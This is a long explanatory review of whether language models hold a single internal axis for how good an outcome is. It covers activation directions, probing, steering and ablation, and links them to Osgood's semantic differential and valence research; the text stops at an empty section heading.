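# Do language models carry a general internal axis for how good an outcome is?

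## What a general axis of goodness would be, and how directions in a model are found

A large language model is a computer program that takes a passage of text and computes a probability for every word or word-piece that might come next. It writes by picking a likely one, adding it to the passage and running again. To get from the passage to the prediction, the model computes long lists of numbers. Researchers have often found that a property of the text corresponds to a single direction among these numbers, so that the further along the direction the numbers lie, the more of the property the text has. They have found directions that track several properties related to good and bad: whether a passage is favourable, whether an emotion is pleasant, which task a model will choose, whether an attempt at a problem is heading for success, and whether a statement is true.

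These might all be partial views of one general axis of goodness, or they might be separate axes whose readings rise and fall together because good things tend to appear together in the text that models learn from. Psychologists faced a version of this question in the 1950s, when they found that a good-bad factor explained most of the shared variation in how people rated words. In neuroscience, one theory is that the brain converts different rewards into a "common currency" so that it can compare them. Lu, Song and Wang (2025), in *A Unified Representation Underlying the Judgment of Large Language Models*, asked whether a language model works like that or more like a "Swiss army knife" of separate modules. They point out that finding many readable signals does not settle the question, because signals that look distinct could be projections of a single representation. If a model did carry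 one general axis, people could monitor it to learn what the model treats as desirable.

### Activations, layers and directions

A model first splits text into *tokens*, which are words or pieces of words. Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct, an openly available model, splits "Colosseum" into four tokens, according to *PatchLens* (Lincroft, Chan and colleagues, 2026), a guide to these techniques for non-experts. The model turns each token into a list of numbers, which a stack of *layers* revises one after another. Within a layer, a mechanism called attention brings in information from earlier tokens, and a small neural network then revises each token's list separately. A token's list at a given layer is an *activation*, and the series of its activations from the first layer to the last is the *residual stream*. After the last layer, a step called unembedding turns the final list into a score for every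 token in the vocabulary.

The activation at each token can reflect only that token and the ones before it. In "The villain's plan succeeded", the activation at "villain" cannot reflect the plan's success. So it matters where researchers read the activations. Some read them at the marker that ends a message, where the whole message is available, and others average over many tokens.

An activation in a real model holds thousands of numbers, so it is a point in a space of thousands of dimensions. A *direction*, or axis, is a fixed line through that space, and a point's position along the line is its *projection*, a single score. This approach assumes the linear representation hypothesis. *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (2026) distinguishes a weak form of the hypothesis, that models encode some features approximately as directions, from a strong form, that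 they encode all or nearly all features this way. A goodness axis needs only the weak form. A direction also belongs to a particular layer. Jiang, Kauvar and Lindsey (2026), in *The Value Axis*, looked for a signal of whether a model's current attempt was on track, and found that the directions from layers before the thirteenth were nearly perpendicular to those from layers after it.

### Finding a direction: an example with two numbers

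Suppose a model's activations held two numbers instead of thousands. Descriptions of two good outcomes produce the activations (3, 1) and (5, 3), and descriptions of two bad ones produce (1, 1) and (−1, 3). The average of the good pair is (4, 2) and the average of the bad pair is (0, 2). Subtracting the second average from the first gives (4, 0), the *difference of means*. It points entirely along the first number because the second number has the same average in both pairs and cancels.

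Scaled to length one, this direction is (1, 0). The projection of a new activation, (3, 6), onto it is 3 × 1 + 6 × 0 = 3. The good average projects to 4 and the bad average to 0, so the midpoint is 2 and the new activation falls on the good side.

Jiang and colleagues built their axis in essentially this way, using conversations in which a model guesses at a hidden rule. They averaged the activations just after the words that satisfied the rule and subtracted the average just before those words. In *Emotion Concepts and their Function in a Large Language Model*, Sofroniew, Kauvar and colleagues (2026) averaged a model's activations over stories about one emotion and subtracted the average across emotions. Because a difference of means picks up anything that differs between the two sets of text, they also measured how activations vary on emotionally neutral text and removed the main directions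 of that variation from their emotion directions.

A *linear probe* finds a direction by fitting instead of averaging. It predicts a label from a weighted sum of the numbers in the activation, plus a constant. The weights are adjusted to make the prediction as accurate as possible, and they then serve as the direction. Gilg, Beckmann and colleagues (2026), in *Probing Persona-Dependent Preferences in Language Models*, fitted such a probe on 4,000 tasks to predict how strongly a model favours each one. A more complex probe might well predict better, but *Representation Engineering for Large-Language Models* (2025) warns that complex probes risk picking up features that the network itself does not use.

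*Principal component analysis*, or PCA, uses no labels. It finds the line along which a set of points spreads out most, then the line perpendicular to it along which they spread out next most, and so on. The four points above have their centre at (2, 2). Their squared distances from the centre add up to 20 along the first number and 4 along the second, so the first component is again (1, 0), and it accounts for 20/24, or 83%, of the variation.

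That agreement depends on the example. If the second number in each pair were five times larger, as if it recorded the length of the passage, the sum along it would be 100. PCA would then return length as its first component, while the difference of means would still be (4, 0). Using the first component as a goodness axis therefore relies on the texts differing mainly in goodness. Lu and colleagues found their axis by PCA on 175 statements about values, chosen so that the model would support about as many as it opposed. The first component accounted for 26.3% of the variation, and they had to check separately that it followed the model's verdicts.

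Sparse dictionaries, which rebuild an activation as a sum of a few features from a large learned set, offer a further source of directions.

### Four statistics

*Cosine* measures how closely two directions align. It is 1 if they are the same, 0 if they are perpendicular and −1 if they are opposite. In a space of several thousand dimensions, two random directions nearly always have a cosine within a few hundredths of zero, so even a small cosine can be well above chance. *Linear Representations of Sentiment in Large Language Models* (Tigges, Hollinsworth and colleagues, 2023) used cosines to compare five ways of finding a direction for favourable text in the small model GPT-2. The directions found by difference of means and a linear probe had a cosine of 0.99, those found by difference of means and PCA had 0.95, and the least similar pair had 0.73. A random direction never had a cosine above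 0.03 with any of the five. All five methods used the same adjectives, so their agreement supports the methods but is little evidence of what the direction means.

Some researchers, including Jiang and colleagues, also use the cosine itself as the score. This discards the length of the activation, which can change the order of the results. In the two-number example, the new point (3, 6) has a higher projection than the bad outcome (1, 1) (3 against 1) but a lower cosine with the axis (0.45 against 0.71).

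*Correlation*, or Pearson's r, compares two lists of scores for the same items. It ranges from −1 to 1, where 1 means the scores rise together in a straight line. Gilg and colleagues report a correlation of about 0.87 between their probe's predictions and the preferences of the model Gemma-3-27B on tasks they had not used to fit the probe. Correlation compares the readings that two directions give on a set of texts, so it can differ from their cosine, which compares the directions themselves.

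*AUROC*, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, is the chance that a randomly chosen good example scores above a randomly chosen bad one. Random scoring gives 0.5 and perfect sorting gives 1. In the example, the good outcomes score 3 and 5 and the bad ones score 1 and −1, so the good outcome scores higher in all four pairs and the AUROC is 1. If we add a bad outcome that scores 4, the good outcome scores higher in five of the six pairs, and the AUROC falls to 0.83. Jiang and colleagues' axis had an AUROC above 0.95 on hidden rules that were not used to build it.

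*Cohen's d* measures how wide the gap between two groups is, which AUROC does not. It is the distance between the group averages divided by the typical spread within the groups. In the example the averages lie 4 apart and the spread is about 1.4, so d is about 2.8. By convention, 0.8 counts as large. When Jiang and colleagues compared working computer code with the same code after shuffling its lines, d was 1.05, and when they only replaced the variable names with single letters, it was 0.69.

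### Interfering with a direction

The methods described so far only measure activations. *Steering* changes them while the model runs, by adding a multiple of the direction. Adding 4 units of (1, 0) to the bad outcome (−1, 3) turns it into (3, 3), which scores like a good one. Researchers then look for a change in what the model writes or chooses. A big enough push in any direction can take activations far outside their normal range, and Tigges and colleagues say they are wary of the technique for that reason. Researchers usually add a random direction of the same size as a check. In an experiment on Gemma, Gilg and colleagues added their direction to the words describing one task and subtracted it from the words describing another. As they went from the most negative setting to the most positive, the model went from choosing the first task about 1% of the time to about 99%, while random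 directions had no effect.

*Ablation* removes a direction by subtracting each activation's projection along it. In the example, (5, 3) becomes (0, 3). The good outcomes are then (0, 1) and (0, 3), and so are the bad ones, so no method could tell them apart. Ablation is seldom this complete in real models. *A Shared Valence Axis Across Modern LLMs and Human EEG* (2026) reports removing an axis for pleasantness from the activations of the model Qwen3-4B and training a fresh probe on what was left. The probe's AUROC for telling favourable from unfavourable film reviews fell only from 0.909 to 0.907. But Radwan (2026), in *Nine Emotion Centroids*, found that removing such an axis cut accuracy at the same sort of task by between 5.5 and 37.2 percentage points in three models. Removing random directions cut it by at most 0.88 points. These results can both be right, because a fresh probe can use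 whatever information survives elsewhere in the activation, even if some process that relied on the removed direction now does worse.

A related method, *activation patching*, replaces an activation in one run of the model with one from another run. In an example from Lincroft and colleagues, the model places the Colosseum in Paris after a state from a sentence about the Eiffel Tower is copied into one about the Colosseum.

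The *logit lens* helps researchers name a direction. It applies the model's final unembedding step to an intermediate activation, or to the direction itself, and returns the tokens it favours most. Sofroniew and colleagues' direction for "desperate" raised "urgent" and "bankrupt". The top tokens for Jiang and colleagues' axis included Chinese phrases meaning "figure out a way" and "bonus points". These lists are only suggestive. *Eliciting Latent Predictions from Transformers with the Tuned Lens* (2023), which credits the method to nostalgebraist (2020), shows that the method favours some vocabulary items over others until the very end of the network. Lincroft and colleagues also note that information a model relies on later may never show up as a top token.

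### Base models, post-training and personas

Developers train a language model in two stages. In the first, *pre-training*, they show it a very large amount of text and adjust its internal settings so that it gives more probability to the words that come next. The result is a *base model*, which can continue any kind of document. Its training text includes fiction, arguments and complaints, and Sofroniew and colleagues suggest that representing people's emotional states probably helps it predict what those people will say next.

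*Post-training* trains the base model to answer requests. Much of it is *reinforcement learning*, in which the model produces outputs, a scoring process gives each one a number called the reward, and training makes high-reward outputs more likely. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, the scores come from people's ratings, usually through a second model trained to predict them.

The resulting model plays a character, or *persona*. Sofroniew and colleagues compare the model to an author and the helpful assistant to a character in the author's novel. The assistant is the default persona, but a prompt can call up others. Gilg and colleagues studied seven personas, including an evil one. Different personas can rank the same outcomes differently, which makes it harder to say what "the model" finds good.

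An axis of goodness could arise at either stage. A model might learn it from human writing before the rewards begin, or the rewards might produce it. In *Reinforcement Learning in Language Models Recruits a Shared Functional Welfare Axis*, Han and colleagues (2026) favour human writing as the source of the axis they study, which they describe as an estimate of how well the system is doing relative to its goals. They found the axis by rewarding and punishing models in a maze, but steering with it had the same kinds of effect on models that had never been trained on the maze. They do not claim that the models experience anything.

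### Three claims of rising strength

The weakest claim about goodness in a model is that it is *readable*, meaning that a probe can use activations to tell good from bad on new examples of the kind it was trained on. The evidence for this is held-out accuracy, which is fairly easy to get because activations contain a great deal of information about the text, and the probe can use any feature that correlates with goodness. Gilg and colleagues checked whether their probe relied only on topic by training a second probe on the output of a text encoder, a separate model that summarises what a passage is about but makes no choices among tasks. The probe on the choosing model's activations did better, so topic alone did not account for its success.

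A stronger claim is that the direction is *general*, meaning that one direction, fixed in advance, sorts good from bad in unrelated domains. Herrmann and Levinstein (2024), in *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs*, set out a parallel requirement for truth, which they call uniformity. They add that a direction whose sign flips with the subject matter does not count as the same code. As a caution, they describe probes that judged simple factual statements with over 80% accuracy. When the test included negated statements, such as "Paris is not the capital of France", accuracy on common facts fell to between 40% and 60%. Many properties, such as being widely believed, coincide with truth on a convenient set of examples, and the same surely goes for goodness. Generality also comes in degrees. For a task-preference direction, carrying over from cooking to mathematics is a much easier test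 than also picking out pleasant emotions and true statements.

The strongest claim is that the model *uses* the direction when it acts. The usual test is whether adding the direction during generation steers the model, and a readable direction can fail it. Radwan's axis was readable in Qwen and Gemma models, but adding it steered only Llama and Mistral models. *Representation in large language models* (2025) discusses a proposal by the philosopher Jacqueline Harding that makes use part of the definition of representation. Under this proposal, an activation pattern represents something only if it carries information about that thing, the system uses the information for its task, and the pattern could in principle misrepresent it.

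Steering tests whether a model uses a direction by adding to it, and ablation does so by removing it. Successful steering shows that the direction *can* change behaviour, though perhaps only at strengths the model would never reach on its own. Harm from ablation is better evidence that the model normally depends on the direction. The kind of effect also matters. *Do bots feel bad?* (Williams, 2026), a philosophical review of this research, argues that making a model talk more cheerfully is not enough to show that a state plays the role of pleasure. Pleasure motivates continuing or repeating something, and displeasure motivates avoiding or stopping it, so experimenters should look for these behaviours in the model.

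The difference between having a direction and being guided by it matters for safety. *What about the experimental result suggesting good behaviors correlate?*, an online essay from If Anyone Builds It on the dangers of superintelligent AI, grants that models may contain a "goodness" concept but denies that this means the concept drives them. A model could use its goodness axis to write convincing film reviews but not to decide what to do with someone's files.

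### Five things "good" can mean

The research projects above measure different things. Tigges and colleagues count a text as good if it is favourable, as a warm review is. In the work of Sofroniew and colleagues, the good end of the scale holds pleasant emotions, such as joy and contentment. Gilg and colleagues measure which options a model ranks high when it has to choose. Jiang and colleagues track whether an attempt is going well, as do Han and colleagues. Lu and colleagues argue that a single axis captures both whether the model accepts a claim as true and what it judges to be good.

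In ordinary text, these properties occur together. "The hero's plan succeeded" is a cheerful sentence about a happy person, most readers want the outcome, the attempt went well, and the sentence is true in the story. A single axis and five separate ones would therefore give the same readings. In "The villain's plan succeeded," the properties no longer all agree. The table below shows how a model in its default assistant persona should read that sentence in a story, as predicted from the definitions rather than measured.

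| Meaning of "good" | Usual name | "The villain's plan succeeded" |
|---|---|---|
| A favourable text | Sentiment | Mixed: "succeeded" is a favourable word and "villain" is not, and the sentence praises nothing |
| A pleasant emotion | Valence | Pleasant for the villain, unpleasant for the victims |
| An outcome ranked high | Utility | Low |
| An attempt going well | Expected success | High for the villain's attempt; the model's own attempt is a separate matter |
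| A claim accepted as true | Assent | High, since the story asserts it |

Each row can change while most of the others stay the same. If a critic writes that the villain's plan succeeded and that the ending is superb, the text becomes more favourable, but the outcome is no better. If the model is asked for a story in which the villain loses and writes one in which the villain wins, its own attempt has failed, even though things went well for the villain.

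Scores on the preference direction, in the utility row, depend on the model's persona. Gilg and colleagues recorded their model's activations on answers that carried out harmful requests and on answers to harmless requests about the same topics. The harmful answers scored 4.52 points lower than the harmless ones under the default assistant persona, but 1.15 points higher under the evil persona.

The emotion row is the most ambiguous because it doesn't specify whose emotion it means. Sofroniew and colleagues found that their emotion directions follow whichever emotion matters at that point in the text, not the emotions of one character, so the reading could change as the story moves from the villain's laughter to the frightened town. These emotions need not be states of the model itself. Williams distinguishes a pleasant state from several things that resemble it, including having a preference,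 judging that something is valuable, believing that someone else is pleased, and playing a part.

One sentence is still not enough for a test. A direction that scores "The villain's plan succeeded" as good may be tracking the success of whatever plan the text describes, or just responding to the word "succeeded". In both cases, it should score "The villain's plan failed" lower, whereas a direction for what the assistant would choose should score it higher. To separate the plan from the word, the story has to report the villain's success without positive words, for instance by saying that by morning the whole town had drunk the water.

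## Evaluation in word meaning: people's ratings and models' word vectors

The word "succeeded" sounds favourable no matter who succeeded. Psychologists call this association *connotation*, or affective meaning, and they named its good–bad factor *evaluation*. Language models learn from text by people who share these associations, so a good–bad direction inside a model may be little more than a copy of that factor. To judge whether it is, we need to know how psychologists found the factor and what they had to assume.

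### How the semantic differential works

The psychologist Charles Osgood became interested in word meaning through synesthesia, in which a sensation in one sense triggers a sensation in another. Heise (2010) recounts in *Surveying Cultures* that Osgood noticed how readily people translated moods into colours and how well they agreed on the matches. He also found that when people judged social concepts, scales as different as fair–unfair, valuable–worthless and high–low all correlated at 0.90 or more. These correlations suggested that a few dimensions might stand in for most of the adjective scales.

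The tool Osgood built to test this is the *semantic differential*. A rater sees a concept, such as "tree", above a set of *bipolar scales*. Each scale has opposite adjectives at its ends and seven positions between them, often labelled "extremely", "quite" and "slightly" on either side of a neutral middle. Researchers code the positions as numbers, for instance from −3 to +3. Suppose the average ratings of four concepts on three scales came out like this (the numbers are invented):

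| Concept | Good–bad | Kind–cruel | Strong–weak |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hero | +3 | +2 | +2 |
| Pacifist | +2 | +3 | −2 |
| Tyrant | −3 | −2 | +2 |
| Coward | −2 | −3 | −2 |

Next, we correlate the scales. Each column averages zero, so we can multiply the first two columns row by row and add up the products, which gives 24. The squares in each of those columns add up to 26, so the correlation is 24/26, or 0.92. For good–bad and strong–weak, the products add up to 6 − 4 − 6 + 4 = 0, so those two scales are uncorrelated.

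Researchers then use *factor analysis* to look for a few underlying dimensions that would account for the whole table of correlations. Its simplest form is principal component analysis on scales with equal spread. Here the first factor combines good–bad and kind–cruel equally and accounts for 64% of the variation. Strong–weak makes up the second factor, which accounts for 33%, and the slight difference between the good–bad and kind–cruel ratings accounts for the remaining 3%. A scale's *loading* measures how closely it is related to a factor, and researchers name each factor after the scales that load highest on it.

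Osgood, George Suci and Percy Tannenbaum reported the full-size version in their 1957 book *The Measurement of Meaning*. One hundred undergraduates rated 20 concepts on 76 scales drawn from Roget's Thesaurus. The first factor in the correlations among the scales was evaluation. The second was *potency* (strong–weak), which included size, weight and toughness. The third was *activity* (active–passive), which included quickness and excitement.

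According to the passage that Heise quotes from the book, evaluation accounted for roughly half to three-quarters of the "extractable" variance, which is the part the factors together capture, not all the variation in the ratings. Potency typically accounted for about half as much as evaluation, and activity for about as much as potency or slightly less. These figures are loose, since in an analysis where evaluation accounted for three-quarters, at most a quarter was left for potency, which is less than half of evaluation's share. Osgood's team also extracted other factors, but those changed from one analysis to the next.

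### Does the choice of scales produce the factor?

In the invented example, evaluation comes first because two of the three scales are about being good. Suppose we replace kind–cruel with a big–little scale that correlates 0.92 with strong–weak and not at all with good–bad. The same arithmetic now gives potency 64% and evaluation 33%. The size of a factor depends on how many scales of each kind go into the analysis, and a thesaurus has many words for praise and blame. Reviewers of the 1957 book had a related complaint that its studies in other languages used translated English scales, so they might only have recovered peculiarities of English.

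Osgood gave his full answer in 1975, in a book with William May and Murray Miron. They ran the study in 21 language communities, including speakers of Dari, Cantonese, Finnish and Kannada, and each community supplied its own scales. One hundred teenage boys in each place completed phrases such as "the ___ butterfly" for 100 nouns, which produced 10,000 adjectives per community. A computer procedure selected adjectives that were frequent, went with many different nouns and did not duplicate one another. A panel of local speakers supplied their opposites. Then 200 more boys rated the 100 nouns on the resulting 50 scales.

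The key analysis combined all 1,050 scales (50 from each of 21 communities) in one table. This treats a noun and its translation as equivalent, which is not quite true, but such errors would weaken the correlations and make a shared factor harder to find. Evaluation was still the first factor, and scales from every community contributed to it. Potency and activity came next, and potency was the least evenly shared of the three.

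That is good evidence that evaluation is not a quirk of English or of Osgood's thesaurus. It is weaker evidence of how large the factor is, because the selection procedure favoured adjectives that go with many nouns, and "good" goes with nearly all of them. The researchers expected evaluative pairs to predominate and told field staff to add ten other pairs that might matter locally. The raters were also a narrow group of schoolboys aged 14 to 18, mostly in cities. Still, the project showed that people who choose their own adjectives choose plenty of evaluative ones, and they presumably do the same when they write the text that language models learn from.

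Evaluation also seems to be more consistent than the other factors across raters with different outlooks. Wozniak compared ratings of 19 concepts on 40 scales from people at the open-minded end, the closed-minded end and the middle of a measure of belief systems. All three groups had an evaluative factor. The middle group also had activity and potency factors, while the groups at the two ends had factors Wozniak named dynamism, predictability and "sensory-ennui".

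### Scales that change with the concept

Darnell (1964) argued in *A Technique for Determining the Evaluative Discrimination Capacity and Polarity* that pooling ratings of many concepts hides how people evaluate things. Being heavy, for example, is usually good in a footballer but bad in a jockey. Suppose people rate "profit" as better, and "loss" as worse, the larger they take it to be. The correlation between large–small and good–bad could then be 1 within "profit" and −1 within "loss". It could be 0 when the ratings are pooled, and factor analysis would then show no relation between size and goodness.

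Darnell tested the idea by asking people to rate the best and worst imaginable examples of each of 20 concepts on 75 scales. A scale counted as evaluative for a concept if people agreed on which end the best example belonged at. Seventy-two of the 75 scales were evaluative for at least one concept, including 44 of the 46 that earlier factor analyses had classed as non-evaluative. Whether a scale was evaluative for one concept did not predict whether it would be for an unrelated one.

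The factors can also change when all the concepts come from one area. In a 1961 study that Darnell discusses, Osgood and two colleagues had American students rate descriptions of ways to live. Evaluation, potency and activity merged into a single factor, which they called "successfulness". When the psychologist Harry Triandis studied concepts related to jobs, evaluation split into an objective and a subjective factor. With a wide mix of concepts, much of the correlation between rating scales comes from contrasts between very different things, such as a mother and a murderer. A narrow set lacks those contrasts, so other patterns in the ratings have more influence on the factors.

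Heise holds that the cross-cultural project neutralised many of the controversies about dimensions, and advises researchers who need sensitive measurements to build scales for their own topic. This only partly answers the objection, because the project again used a deliberate mix of nouns, from "anger" to "Wednesday". Tzeng's *A Quantitative Method for Separation of Semantic Subspaces* gives a better answer. It reanalyses Finnish ratings of 25 concepts, nearly all of them kinds of person, such as "my mother", "policeman" and "thief". Twelve of the 59 scales were ones the cross-cultural project had chosen as markers of its three factors. These twelve still fell into three dimensions, which accounted for 94% of the variation they shared, so the general factors did survive in at least one narrow area.

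Both sides can be right, because evaluation may be a real regularity across mixed concepts and still be a poor guide within some of them. Similarly, a goodness direction fitted to a mixture of texts inside a model could be correct on average but point the wrong way on a particular subject. Herrmann and Levinstein's uniformity requirement rules out this kind of sign flip for truth.

### Pleasant, useful and moral

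People use "good" for a pleasant evening, a useful tool and an honest person. A general factor combines these senses, but whether they group together in ratings depends on what people are rating. In *Two Types of Factors in the Analysis of Semantic Differential Attitude Data*, Mayerberg and Bean (1978) had 311 education students rate six mathematical concepts, including algebra and statistics, on fourteen evaluative scales. The ratings produced nine factors, rather than the single factor that the classic result would suggest. "Valuable", "meaningful", "important" and "useful" formed one factor, "simple" and "easy" formed another, and the good–bad scale was on a factor of its own.

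When they enlarged the sample to 667 students and averaged over the concepts in analysing the scales, three factors remained, which they named important, pleasant and easy. This fits common experience, since many students consider algebra important but dislike it. But the first analysis also showed general evaluation. Four of its nine factors each combined most of the scales for a single concept, so a student who rated formulas favourably on one scale tended to do so on the rest. Students had an overall attitude to each concept, along with more specific judgements that could differ from it.

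Morality separates less cleanly from evaluation. After accounting for the three general factors in the Finnish ratings, Tzeng found four more and named them morality, predictability, humility and sociability. "Moral", "honest" and "trustworthy" loaded on the morality factor, but so did "usual". "Honest" and "trustworthy" also loaded on evaluation. The method sets the extra factors at right angles to the general ones, so it could not have shown that morality is part of evaluation. Moral words seem to express evaluation and something else, which in these ratings looks much like conventional respectability.

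Another objection is that good and bad may be two separate dimensions rather than opposite ends of one. Many people would say that gambling is both very good and very bad, and others don't care about it either way. On a bipolar scale, both groups should mark the middle position, which Heise notes was often labeled "neither, or equally". If good and bad were two dimensions, the scale would record only the difference between them, and factor analysis could not recover the second one. Separating them would take one scale for how good a thing is and another for how bad. A difference of means inside a model has the same limitation, because it yields a single line even if the model represents good and bad separately.

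### From evaluation to valence

The linguist Uriel Weinreich criticized the 1957 book on more basic grounds. He argued that the scales measure the power of words to produce emotional reactions, not meaning in the usual sense. A rating profile does leave out most of what a dictionary would include, and Darnell points out that Osgood's team could not identify a rated concept from its profile. Osgood largely accepted the criticism and from 1962 wrote of "affective meaning". He also acknowledged that his factors resembled three dimensions of feeling that Wilhelm Wundt, a founder of experimental psychology, had proposed in the 1890s. The first of Wundt's dimensions ran from pleasant to unpleasant.

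Emotion researchers use three similar dimensions: *valence* (pleasant–unpleasant), *arousal* (calm–excited) and *dominance* (power or control). These correspond roughly to evaluation, activity and potency. Valence is close to evaluation, but in the strict sense it covers only how pleasant something is, whereas Heise also lists aesthetics, morality and utility under evaluation.

Psychologists have since collected ratings on these dimensions for large parts of the vocabulary. The best-known English set, which Amy Beth Warriner, Victor Kuperman and Marc Brysbaert published in 2013, covers 13,915 words on scales from 1 to 9. Researchers can use such ratings, called *norms*, to look for the dimensions in text. *Psychological Constructs in Shared Semantic Space* (Plisiecki, 2026) used them with GloVe, an older method that gives each word a single fixed list of numbers, here 300, based on the words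 that tend to occur near it. Directions fitted to the Warriner ratings gave scores that correlated with people's ratings at 0.73 for valence, 0.67 for dominance and 0.58 for arousal. GloVe has no goals or conversations and receives no reward, so text alone was enough to produce a usable valence direction.

Dominance was not clearly separate from valence. When Plisiecki used labelled Reddit comments to place 27 emotions in the same space, their dominance and valence scores correlated at 0.96. After he removed the overlap, anger and disgust scored higher on dominance than fear, as theories of emotion predict, but only a small part of dominance was independent of valence.

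His results also bear on the objection about two dimensions. The words nearest the positive end of the valence direction concerned beauty and celebration, such as "stunning" and "inspired", while those nearest the negative end concerned crime and moral condemnation, such as "criminal" and "heinous". If the two ends were opposites, we would expect the negative end to concern ugliness and mourning. This is only suggestive, since it may reflect which topics the web covers in strong language, but it is a reason not to assume that a high score means the opposite of a low one.

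### What the factor describes

Evaluation is a pattern in what words suggest to many people on average. Individual ratings are far noisier than the neat factors imply. Heise reviewed earlier studies and estimated the sources of variation in ratings of a single concept: about 40% was random error, 25% momentary shifts in a person's view, 25% bias and lasting differences between a person and the population, and 10% differences in how people use the scales. Averaging removes nearly all of this variation, including the lasting disagreements, so a valence norm for "hunting" describes a group average rather than any particular person's opinion.

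Rating a word is also different from making a choice. Most people would probably rate "dentist" as less pleasant than "cake", but they still go to the dentist. Connotation does carry some information about choices. Darnell mentions that Osgood's team used ratings to predict how undecided voters would vote. But a decision also depends on the alternatives, the consequences and what the person is trying to achieve, none of which appear on the rating form.

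*Affect control theory*, from sociology, uses the three dimensions to explain behaviour. In this theory, every identity and action has a lasting position on evaluation, potency and activity, called its sentiment. Events create temporary impressions that may differ from the sentiment, and the distance between the two is the *deflection*. To illustrate with invented numbers, suppose people place "a stranger" at (0, 0, 0), and after a stranger pays a mother a compliment, her impression of the stranger is (2, 1, 1). The stranger now seems nicer, and slightly more powerful and lively, than people consider strangers to be, and the deflection is the square root of 4 + 1 + 1, about 2.4. According to the theory, people choose the actions that keep deflection smallest.

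So people in this theory try to *confirm* evaluations rather than raise them as high as possible. A doctor confirms a favourable identity by helping a patient, and someone who has taken on the identity of a bully confirms an unfavourable one by bullying. A language model can likewise continue a story about a bully more plausibly by representing the bully as bad and making the next action bad too. It could use an evaluative direction this way all the time without favouring the good end.

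### The same structure in a language model's word vectors

Mathew, Sikdar and colleagues (2020), in *The POLAR Framework*, appear to have been the first to explicitly apply the semantic differential to word vectors. For each of 1,468 pairs of antonyms, they subtracted one adjective's vector from its opposite's to get a scale. They then described every other word by its position on these scales. "Alaska", for example, should line up more with cold–hot than with hard–soft. They used vectors from GloVe and a similar method, word2vec.

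Kozlowski, Dai and Boutyline (2025), in *Semantic Structure in Large Language Model Embeddings*, applied the idea to large language models and compared the result with a survey in which 1,750 Americans rated words on semantic scales. About 24 people rated each word on each scale. The researchers kept 301 words and 28 scales, after dropping words that the models split into several tokens and scales that were redundant, too noisy or short of antonyms.

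For the models, they used the *embedding matrix*, the table that gives each token its starting vector, a list of numbers, before the first layer. For each scale, they took ten pairs of antonyms, subtracted one vector in each pair from the other, scaled the differences to the same length and averaged them to get a direction. They used the cosine between a word's vector and this direction as the model's "rating" of the word. Across the 28 scales, these ratings correlated with the human ratings at between 0.3 and 0.7 in three Gemma-3 models. Llama and Qwen models gave similar but somewhat weaker results.

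The relations *between* the scales matched better than the individual ratings did. Where two scales correlated strongly in the survey, they tended to correlate strongly in the model too. The correlation between the two sets of correlations was 0.82 for Gemma-3-12B. Principal component analysis then reduced the 28 scales to three components that kept 40 to 55% of the variation, compared with about 11% for three components if the scales had been unrelated. The components compare as follows:

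| Component | People's ratings | Gemma-3 word vectors |
|---|---|---|
| First | Evaluation: "fraud" and "thief" against "graceful" and "peace" | Evaluation: bad–good has the highest loading in all three models |
| Second | Roughly potency: "lazy" and "soft" against "sword" and "army" | "Vibrancy": "plain" and "slow" against "spicy" and "fiery" |
| Third | Activity: "chair" and "box" against "tornado" and "puppies" | Roughly activity: "calm" and "slow" against "rapid" and "danger" |

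Evaluation is the best match, and potency is missing from the models' top three components. The choice of scales cannot fully explain this, because people's ratings on the same 28 scales did yield something like potency, though it was untidy, with passive–active and slow–fast loading highest. Plisiecki's finding that dominance nearly coincides with valence in GloVe suggests another explanation, that text separates power from goodness less clearly than people do when asked directly about strength. Neither study tested this. The older concern about scale selection also applies to the models' first component, since researchers again chose the 28 scales.

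The 28 directions can have a first component that captures evaluation without all lying along a single axis. Kozlowski and colleagues report that many pairs of scale directions had cosines below 0.05, and many others had cosines between 0.1 and 0.3. Cosines in the higher range are well above chance, but even at 0.3, only 9% of one direction's squared length lies along the other. Kind–cruel and beautiful–ugly can therefore share an evaluative part and still be mostly different directions.

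### Moving a word along one scale

The shared part affects the model's answers. Kozlowski and colleagues added a multiple of one scale direction, 35% as long as the word's vector, to that vector and then rescaled the result to the original length. They asked the model which of two opposite adjectives it associated more with the word, and compared the probabilities of the two answers. To limit the influence of wording, they repeated this with ten pairs of antonyms per scale and in both orders. Moving "winter" towards "beautiful", for instance, also made the model more likely to call winter kind.

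These side effects were larger when the cosine between the two scale directions was larger. In the smallest model, a push along one direction shifted answers on the other scale by about 10 percentage points on average for the most closely aligned pairs. The effects in the 12- and 27-billion-parameter models were smaller but still clear. The overlap in meaning between scales therefore predicted the side effects of steering, which earlier work had mostly treated as random interference between features that happen to overlap.

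*Whitening* is an existing technique for removing the overlap between directions. It rescales the whole space so that no direction has more variation than another. This reduced side effects, but it also lowered the average correlation with human ratings by about 20%. Part of knowing what "kind" means, at least as people use the word, is apparently knowing that kind things are also good and soft, so a perfectly isolated kindness direction would be less accurate.

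This experiment meets the test of use from the previous section, but only for a limited task. The model used the directions to answer questions about what words suggest, which is close to filling in one of Osgood's forms. It did not choose between better and worse outcomes. The vectors also come from before the first layer, where "succeeded" has the same vector whether the subject is a hero or a villain.

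### Valence across languages

If the models' evaluative component comes from human connotation, it should be similar across languages. Sikora, Lenartowicz and Plisiecki (2026), in *Supervised Semantic Differential for Cross-Cultural Concept Analysis*, tested this for English, Polish and French, using fixed word vectors like GloVe's, not a language model. Earlier researchers had rotated the vectors into a shared space, so that words and their translations lie close together. Sikora et al. fitted a separate direction to each language's norms. The table gives 95% intervals for the cosines between the directions. French has no dominance norms.

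| Languages | Valence | Arousal | Dominance |
|---|---|---|---|
| English and Polish | 0.87 to 0.89 | 0.79 to 0.82 | 0.64 to 0.72 |
| English and French | 0.69 to 0.80 | 0.64 to 0.73 | – |
| Polish and French | 0.64 to 0.75 | 0.65 to 0.74 | – |

All of these figures are far above chance. Sikora and colleagues conclude that valence is the most widely shared of the three dimensions, and the English–Polish figures support this. The comparisons involving French are less decisive because the intervals for valence and arousal overlap, and for Polish–French they are almost identical. The French norms cover only 1,031 words, compared with 4,905 in Polish and 13,915 in English, so the weaker agreement may partly reflect the smaller sample of words.

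Part of the agreement also comes from the method, because the shared space places translations close together from the start. The result therefore depends on speakers of the three languages giving similar ratings to words with similar meanings, which is more or less what Osgood's 21 communities did. Dominance again gave the weakest results. The Polish dominance direction leaned towards words for monarchs and warlords, while the English one leaned towards words about kitchens, meals and apologies. Some other differences, such as clusters of Polish place names and Québécois surnames, were plainly accidents of the text collections.

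### If the axis comes from text

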